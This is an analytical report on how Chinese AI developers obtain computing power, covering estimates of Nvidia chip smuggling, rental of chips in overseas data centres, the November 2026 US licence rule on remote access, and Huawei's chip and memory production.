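C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China over three years, worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS says these numbers almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the records. Malaysia,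 which has required permits for exports of American AI chips since 2025, intercepted a single shipment worth almost as much as those 50 combined, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are thousands of times larger than the number in C4ADS's procurement records, and they depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. CNAS used a statistical model of known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

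As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since anyone can advertise chips they don't have.

Epoch AI made two estimates for 2024 and 2025 combined. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, and about nine-tenths of that comes from just two cases:

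- **Supermicro.** Prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The indictment says outright that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though it implies that the full amount was much larger.
- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company appears to have about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips in its data centres than it imported. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

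Epoch AI then assumed that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. This estimate is partly a guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 300,000 by 25% would give 1.2 million H100e, but the median from this method is about 530,000 because Epoch AI also discounted for allegations that may be false or exaggerated.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers. The number of chips per seller is far less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

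Combining the two estimates produced the overall figure of 660,000 H100e. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because both rely on some of the same cases. The market estimate also uses several inputs from CNAS, so it can't confirm CNAS's result.

Epoch AI's report compares its figures with the earlier ones, year by year:

| Year | Source | Chips (90% range) | H100e (90% range) |
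|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The medians are closer for the number of chips than for H100e because the sources disagree about which chips smugglers carried. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, and CNAS assumed about 67%. All the sources point to an increase in 2025, when more powerful Blackwell chips became available.

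China's customs statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, it would represent very roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling data, or about a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

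Importers have less reason to hide such servers from China than from Malaysia, because Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling chips that the United States has restricted. But the gap could also have an innocent explanation, since Chinese customs generally records where goods were made. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can appear in China's data as an import from Malaysia without appearing in Malaysia's data as an export to China.

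None of these estimates covers 2026, and it's unclear whether smuggling has increased or decreased since. More than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was unavailable, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall when Washington promised new H20 licences. Recent prosecutions may have reduced the supply of smuggled chips. But Beijing's limits on the H200 have left Chinese companies short of the chips that were supposed to make smuggling less attractive.

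## Renting American chips in overseas data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, in overseas data centres without permission from Washington or Beijing. A cloud company buys the chips and installs them in a country such as Malaysia, and the Chinese customer uses them over a network, so the chips never enter China. According to ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, renting gave Chinese companies about 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than legal imports and smuggling combined. On November 19, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for large rentals.

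### Why renting was legal

American export law developed to control the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a customer in Beijing even if shipping those chips to Beijing would have required a licence.

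Exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was, even if the chips were going to Singapore. Beijing criticised American guidance on this rule in mid-2026, but lawyers saw it as more of a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026) in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't freely buy a Blackwell server, but it could rent one from a Malaysian company.

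In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using GB300s in Thailand, possibly to train its models, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Acquiring the servers would have required a licence, but using GB300s in Thailand could have been legal if a non-Chinese company owned them.

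### What Chinese companies rent

ByteDance has the largest known arrangements, mostly in Southeast Asia. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, built a cluster for it in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance also planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. Those chips would equal about 82,000 H100e, more than a third of the arithmetic speed of all the H20s Nvidia sold to China. The plan doesn't establish how many of the chips are running.

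In Johor, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report mentioned in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Moonshot is much smaller than either group but may depend more on renting. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3 model (cited in KIberblick, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips for a significantly larger successor soon after releasing K3 in July 2026.

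By early November Moonshot had extended its search to European "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and American law still didn't stop them from selling to Moonshot, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. The company wanted at least 8,000 Blackwell chips, according to a CNBC report cited by Dobler (2026), in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*. It mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, Tom's Hardware reported.

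If the 8,000 chips were B200s, they would equal about 18,000 H100e. Running at a third of their peak speed, they could complete the training run in the earlier example, for a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max, in just under four months. Renting them would also be expensive for a start-up. The Business Times gives a rental price of $7.72 an hour for one B300, a newer Blackwell chip, at the end of October. At that price, 8,000 chips would cost about $540 million a year, although customers who sign long contracts usually pay less.

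### What Chinese law allows abroad

Chinese data law limits how these companies can use an overseas cluster. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules in March 2024 that generally require a company to pass a government security assessment before it sends more than a million people's personal information abroad in a year. For sensitive personal information, the threshold is 10,000 people. A company also needs an assessment to export "important data", which covers information whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

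Doubao has far more than a million users, who may tell it about their health, money and family problems. Answering them from Johor, in Malaysia, would send those conversations out of China. ByteDance therefore has a strong reason to serve its mainland users from chips in China, even when it has faster ones in Malaysia.

Training is easier to move overseas. A developer can assemble text from the public internet, or have a model write it, and copy the data to the overseas site before the run starts. When the run ends, the developer copies the parameters back to China. For a model like Qwen3.8-Max, they take up 2.4 terabytes at one byte each, which can fit on a portable hard drive. Post-training on records of how mainland users behave is harder abroad, because the rules protect those records.

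Serving foreign users raises fewer problems under these rules. ByteDance would need computing power near TikTok's users even if it could import every chip it wanted, so some of its overseas capacity is not a way around export controls.

### The licence rule of November 2026

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The licence requirement applies to the export of the chips, and the bureau did not redefine cloud computing itself as an export.

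"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator must count "linked" data centres together, meaning sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Two halls that jointly train one model would presumably count as one, even in different towns.

The licence requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, that change of use needs a licence. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. They can't protect themselves by not asking, because American export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it.

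Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal.

Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

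Because Oracle is American, it can still bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence, but it needs a licence to use them for ByteDance above the threshold. Aolani Cloud, another ByteDance supplier, would need both licences for any new chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which also tightens checks on foundries and chip packagers. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government put the rule into force without first asking for comments, citing a 2018 export control law. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and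 BIS could still revise the terms.

### How many chips the threshold allows

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips it allows. For the H100, that is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758, but the numbers for other Nvidia chips are very different:

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 5,070 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | about 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |
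| B300 | about 54,000 | about 222 |

The TPP figures come from Nvidia's published speeds. KIberblick gives similar limits of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The B300's limit is so low because its TPP comes from its 4-bit speed. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so three racks of B300s (216 chips) would be just under the limit.

The H20's number is probably hypothetical, because the chip seems to fall just outside the categories that Morrison Foerster lists for the new control. Few Chinese companies would rent H20s abroad anyway, since they already have so many at home.

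In the reported deals, ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would be 108 times the threshold, and the 8,000 B200s for Moonshot would be 24 times the threshold. To rent 1 million H100e without a licence, Chinese companies would have to spread them over at least 1,320 unlinked data centres.

A developer couldn't train a leading model below the limit. Training a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max would take 758 H100s more than seven years at a third of their peak speed. Splitting the run among many small sites would require linking them, and the operator would have to count linked sites together toward the limit.

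Inference is easier than training to split across sites, because each data centre can serve users independently. At the favourable benchmark rate cited earlier, about 18 million tokens an hour per H100e, a site with 758 H100s could produce over 300 billion tokens a day. Real services would produce fewer, but several such sites could still support a sizeable business. Moonshot could in principle spread 8,000 B200s for inference over 25 separate sites, though finding and running them would be inconvenient. The threshold therefore restricts training much more than inference, which fits BIS's stated aim of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

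### The exception for recommender systems

BIS does not require the data-centre licence for "commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers or social media companies", because it says these functions don't pose the same threat to national security. A recommender system predicts what each user is likely to watch or buy and ranks the choices accordingly. TikTok's main feed is probably the best-known example.

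The exception depends on what the chips are used for, and BIS doesn't extend it to everything a social media company runs. ByteDance can still rent unlimited American chips to rank TikTok's videos, but if Seed wants to train a language model on them, the supplier needs a licence above 12,000,000 TPP. Running a chatbot and generating adverts with TikTok's tools also seem to fall outside the exception, because neither involves recommending videos.

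Without the exception, the rule would have severely affected TikTok. ChinaTalk estimated that recommendation systems in China alone use about 30,000 H100e, or 40 times the threshold. If TikTok's systems abroad need even a tenth of that, they exceed the threshold about four times over. BIS has exempted TikTok, which has a huge international audience, while targeting ByteDance's AI research.

The exception also lets ByteDance keep its relationships with overseas cloud companies and go on running TikTok with the newest chips. The exception is of little use to ByteDance's smaller rivals Moonshot and Z.AI, which have no large shopping or video service.

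However, ByteDance can't lawfully treat those chips as a reserve for Seed. Switching a large cluster from ranking videos to training language models would be a change of use. The switch requires only new software, and the two jobs have become harder to tell apart because newer recommender systems often use the same type of neural network as language models. Counting the chips would not show an inspector which job they were doing.

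The exception also appears to cover only the data-centre licence. A non-US supplier bringing new chips into Malaysia for TikTok would probably still need the separate licence for Malaysia.

### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Reuters published the first account of the rule's effects on November 26, a week after the rule took effect. Z.AI had planned to release its next main model, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November but had missed that date, according to the report, carried by The Business Times. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation.

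The new rule can't have caused much of that delay, because it had been in force for only a few days and existing suppliers could continue until February. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. The same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says that a new design lets the model match others with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the design should be useful to Z.AI whether or not it can rent chips abroad.

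Z.AI has also partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If Chinese chips were enough to train GLM-5.5 on schedule, a rule about American chips abroad wouldn't delay it. The forecast of a delay therefore implies that either Z.AI still relies on rented Nvidia chips or its new data centre isn't ready for a job of that size.

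Moonshot's position looks worse, because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas access. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would arrive in about January 2027 after the usual gap, or in the middle of 2027 after a gap of a year.

A complete loss of access is the extreme case, since BIS allows rentals below the threshold and may license larger ones. According to Constantin, Moonshot has stepped up its efforts in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule applies to exports of advanced American chips to data centres anywhere abroad, including Europe. But a European company might have a better chance of getting a licence, or enough spare capacity to rent Moonshot smaller clusters at separate sites.

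Most of what is known comes from a few anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. Insiders may have reasons to blame Washington for a delay that also has technical causes. The November date was missed, but it will be hard to establish how much of any later delay the rule caused, because safeguards against distillation are tightening at the same time.

The rental market had also begun to react by the end of November. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The price fall is small, though, and could have causes unrelated to Chinese demand.

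### Doubts about enforcement

BIS can photograph a data centre from space and check who bought its chips, but it can't learn from either who is using them remotely. In Alibaba's arrangement in Johor, for example, a supplier that sold chips to Speedmatrix, or a landlord such as YTL, might never deal directly with the company that used them. BIS wants everyone in such a chain to check for hidden Chinese ownership, but an intermediary that wants the business has little reason to check thoroughly.

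Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, appears to be missing about 50,000 Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of deals worth $12 billion between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The case suggests how long the renting of chips overseas can go on. If investigators still can't say where the missing chips went, they will find it even harder to learn what software ran on chips that stayed in place.

BIS also has more power over future chip shipments than over chips already delivered. An operator that serves Chinese customers without a licence mainly risks being unable to buy more American chips, and the Blackwells it already has can keep earning money for years. An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation will take that risk seriously, but one that has sold most of its capacity to a single Chinese customer may keep the customer anyway.

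Some operators may challenge BIS instead. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are contestable. For 17 years, operators could cite a BIS opinion that cloud computing was outside its regulations.

BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The Business Times reported that Malaysia was preparing to warn data centres about companies on American blacklists. Malaysian officials can enter a data centre in Johor and demand its customer records, so their cooperation may matter more than anything BIS can do from Washington.

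The rule controls chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. However, the US government could watch American companies more easily, and few of them would want to explain a large Chinese training run on their own premises.

The effect on Chinese companies will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants. It has already approved large sales of H200s to Chinese companies, and it now requires a Malaysian data centre to get a licence to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company. BIS could reasonably approve that rental but refuse one for a large cluster of Blackwells, which it doesn't license for China at all. Chinese companies would then keep some of their overseas capacity but lose the newest chips, which were their main reason to rent abroad.

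## Chips designed and made in China

A chip made entirely in China needs neither an American export licence nor Beijing's permission to import it. But most AI chips sold as Chinese have contained important foreign parts. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) reports that a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had smuggled or stockpiled large amounts of both, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese chipmakers therefore have to replace the foreign parts while trying to make more chips.

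### The designers

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's main Chinese rivals are Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Liu (2026), in the South China Morning Post, lists a second tier of Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads and Enflame.

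China has many chip designers, but even Huawei's newest chip is slow by American standards. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. With 4-bit numbers it reaches 2,000 trillion, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed in each of the next two generations. Epoch AI expects the second of these, the Ascend 970, to come close to Nvidia's B200 when it ships in late 2028. The B200 arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind.

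### Fabrication at SMIC

SMIC is the only foundry in China that can make 7-nanometre-class chips. It can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns, so it prints these patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026), which describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, reports that the Chinese process also trails in efficiency.

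Manufacturing faults are a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because each piece of silicon, or die, is larger and more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor. If 70% of those dies work, the same density of faults would ruin most dies of 800 mm²:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

Only about 12% would work. By the same formula, 18% of dies would work at 665 mm², the size of each of the two dies in an Ascend 910C, and 35% would work at 400 mm². Huawei made each of the two dies in the Ascend 950 roughly 400 mm², probably for this reason. Chipmakers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, so the real losses may be smaller.

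It's unclear whether SMIC has enough capacity for AI processors. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than the quality of Chinese designs. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. But that figure includes older production lines, so it doesn't show how busy the lines for AI processors are. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) doesn't show this either. It reports that SMIC's co-chief executive said in November that AI-related demand had grown for specialty memory, controller and other supporting chips.

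An older SemiAnalysis estimate put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has space for about 140 dies of the Ascend 950's size. If 35% of them work, that is enough for roughly 25 chips, so a million chips would need 40,000 wafers, less than one month's capacity. Huawei's phone processors and other companies' chips also need some of those wafers, but SMIC should still be able to make more Ascend processors than Huawei can get memory for. If 15 chipmakers really are short of wafers, the estimate of either capacity or yield is probably too high.

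### TSMC and Samsung after the November rule

Chinese designers have also used foreign foundries, sometimes illegally. Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo, according to the House Select Committee on China.

In January 2025 BIS made such schemes harder. Foundries and chip packagers must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. They need a licence to export it unless they can show that it isn't one. For certain Chinese designs, TSMC could show this by checking the chip's computing power and other technical characteristics itself. Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 19, 2026, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

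The rule that restricted overseas rentals on that date also closed this route. Morrison Foerster notes that, as with rentals, the rule applies based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so ordering through a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid it. BIS also cut back a fast track for chips handled by approved packaging companies, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in other countries. Customers on the American list of approved designers, such as Nvidia and Apple, face fewer obstacles, but the list includes no company from mainland China.

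TSMC quickly suspended some Chinese orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below, pending American licences. It is generally limiting the affected customers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and their chips can't use HBM or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips use processes of 7 nanometres or smaller, so these customers effectively can't get a competitive AI chip from TSMC. TSMC is also checking customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes. The Straits Times reports that Samsung has also suspended some shipments.

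*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that the rule also threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, because foundries can no longer rely on a customer's description of what a chip can do.

Huawei loses little directly, because it already had to order from TSMC through a front company. Smaller designers and internet companies with their own chips lose more, because without a licence they have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity.

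### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is the main bottleneck in the supply chain. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last months of 2024, before American export controls took effect, and Huawei has used much of that supply. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the obvious replacement supplier, but it has only begun to expand HBM production. Epoch AI uses an estimate from SemiAnalysis that CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

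Progress so far is hard to verify. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was selling chips with HBM but hadn't said who made the HBM.

The shortage has shaped Huawei's products. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR's memory moves 1,600 gigabytes a second, and Epoch AI infers from a photograph of the chip that it is a cheaper type of memory, similar to that in phones. The 950DT uses HBM, which moves 4,000 gigabytes a second. By the earlier rough calculation for Qwen3.8-Max, the 950PR's memory would be fast enough for about 17 tokens a second and the 950DT's for about 42.

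Prices have also risen. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Epoch AI had assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, which would give it the same memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it offers about half the B300's memory speed per dollar. A buyer also pays roughly $74,000 per H100e, nearly as much per H100e as Chinese companies paid for the H20.

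Packaging substrates, the small boards that connect a finished chip to its circuit board, are also in short supply. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Huawei, ByteDance and others are competing for them, and that ByteDance plans to spend 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) a year on them by 2030. That is a very large amount for one component, so the figure may include other parts of the chips.

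### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

Epoch AI built its forecast for 2026 by working out how many chips Huawei can supply with each type of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

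These 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to reach 23 million H100e, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, that figure would be only 6%. The total is still large for China. In one year, Huawei would make more computing power than the 700,000 H100e that ChinaTalk counted for all its chips up to the spring of 2026.

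Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if it had only Chinese HBM. On the same basis, Huawei's 2026 output is about 120,000 H100e, or 0.5% of Nvidia's, so its share would double by 2028. The 4% figure is higher because it includes chips made with smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory.

The forecast depends on several assumptions:

- CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis expects, and a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM.
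- Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM and 75% of CXMT's in 2026. Its share of CXMT's supply falls to 65% by 2028, as other Chinese designers need more.
- It takes five months to turn a new memory wafer into part of a finished AI chip.
- Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in the next two years.

If Downing is right that Chinese HBM wasn't yet in volume production in November, the figure of 240,000 chips for 2026 may already be too high. The 2028 forecast, however, is rather low for Huawei because it leaves out slower memory. If Huawei also made 750,000 chips like the 950PR that year, they would add about 380,000 H100e and raise its share to roughly 1.4%. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for inference, Huawei would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone.

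Smuggling HBM wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

More memory has a limited effect because Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together give it almost 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much HBM but to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would still have about 100 times as much in total.

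Epoch AI also describes a much more optimistic case for 2030, in which China's total memory production grows rapidly and 30% of it goes to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100e, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

*Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, is even more optimistic. It predicts that China will catch up in advanced HBM in 2028 and in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. But Huawei achieved much of that growth with TSMC's dies and Korean memory, so the increase is a poor guide to how fast Huawei can grow without them.

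### Large systems and software

Huawei partly makes up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips and can perform 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. SemiAnalysis calculates that this is almost twice as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, because Huawei uses five times as many chips, each about a third as fast.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and will connect up to 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, all the chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips, so it puts 64 in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group, and links eight groups. Data travelling between distant chips must share connections, which may become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how serious this is, according to Epoch AI.

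Using many slow chips instead of fewer fast ones also takes more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia provides 81,000 H100e with 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s uses up to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and Nvidia's newer systems do much more computing with the same power.

Software is another weakness. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. An earlier Epoch AI article described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. The Ascend 950 should be easier to program because its hardware supports the programming method that CUDA uses. Huawei has also made much of CANN open source, so developers can fix problems themselves. If Chinese laboratories use Ascend chips more, they will find more of the faults, but they still prefer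 Nvidia chips when they can get them.

### Running models on Chinese chips

Chinese chips are already useful for inference, which has two stages that need different hardware. During prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time and repeatedly fetches data from memory. A company can use Huawei's cheaper 950PR for prefill and save the scarcer 950DT for decoding.

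On November 26, 2026, DeepSeek updated its code for the Ascend 950 in FlashMLA, a public library. The code for sparse attention during prefill ran at up to 425 trillion operations a second, or about 98.5% of the chip's peak, according to 吕. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the others, and the sparse version saves work by considering only some of them. That puts the chip's peak at about 431 trillion operations a second. This peak is less than half the Ascend 950's advertised 8-bit speed, so DeepSeek was probably using 16-bit numbers.

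This is impressive programming, but it doesn't mean that a whole Ascend system runs at 98.5% of its peak, because a model also has to do other kinds of arithmetic, fetch data from memory and exchange results between chips. If half of its arithmetic runs at 98.5% of peak and the other half at 30%, the slower half takes more than three times as long, and the chip averages only 46% of its peak. Decoding may be slower still, since its speed often depends on memory. Even a mature system's speed can vary widely with the software it runs. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same type of Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

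DeepSeek has also released production code for running its models on Ascend. The brokerage Citic Securities reports that key parts of prefill and decoding use more than 98% of the 950DT's computing power with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That figure measures use of the chip's own capacity, and Citic says performance still trails advanced foreign hardware.

MiniMax adapted its new M4 model to run on the Ascend 950DT and T-Head's Zhenwu M890. M4 needs only a quarter as much memory per token as the previous version to store its record of the conversation so far, and it moves most of this record from HBM to ordinary solid-state drives. MiniMax says these changes made decoding eight times as fast. They reduce the need for HBM, though developers with Nvidia chips can use many of the same methods.

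### Training on Chinese chips

Training has been much harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support the model. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Tech Buzz China points out that Huawei didn't specify which stage, and fine-tuning a model takes far less computing power than pre-training it.

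In December 2026, Yicai Global reported ByteDance's claim that it had completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. DeepSeek's earlier failure had put this stage in doubt, so this is good evidence that Chinese hardware and software can now complete it.

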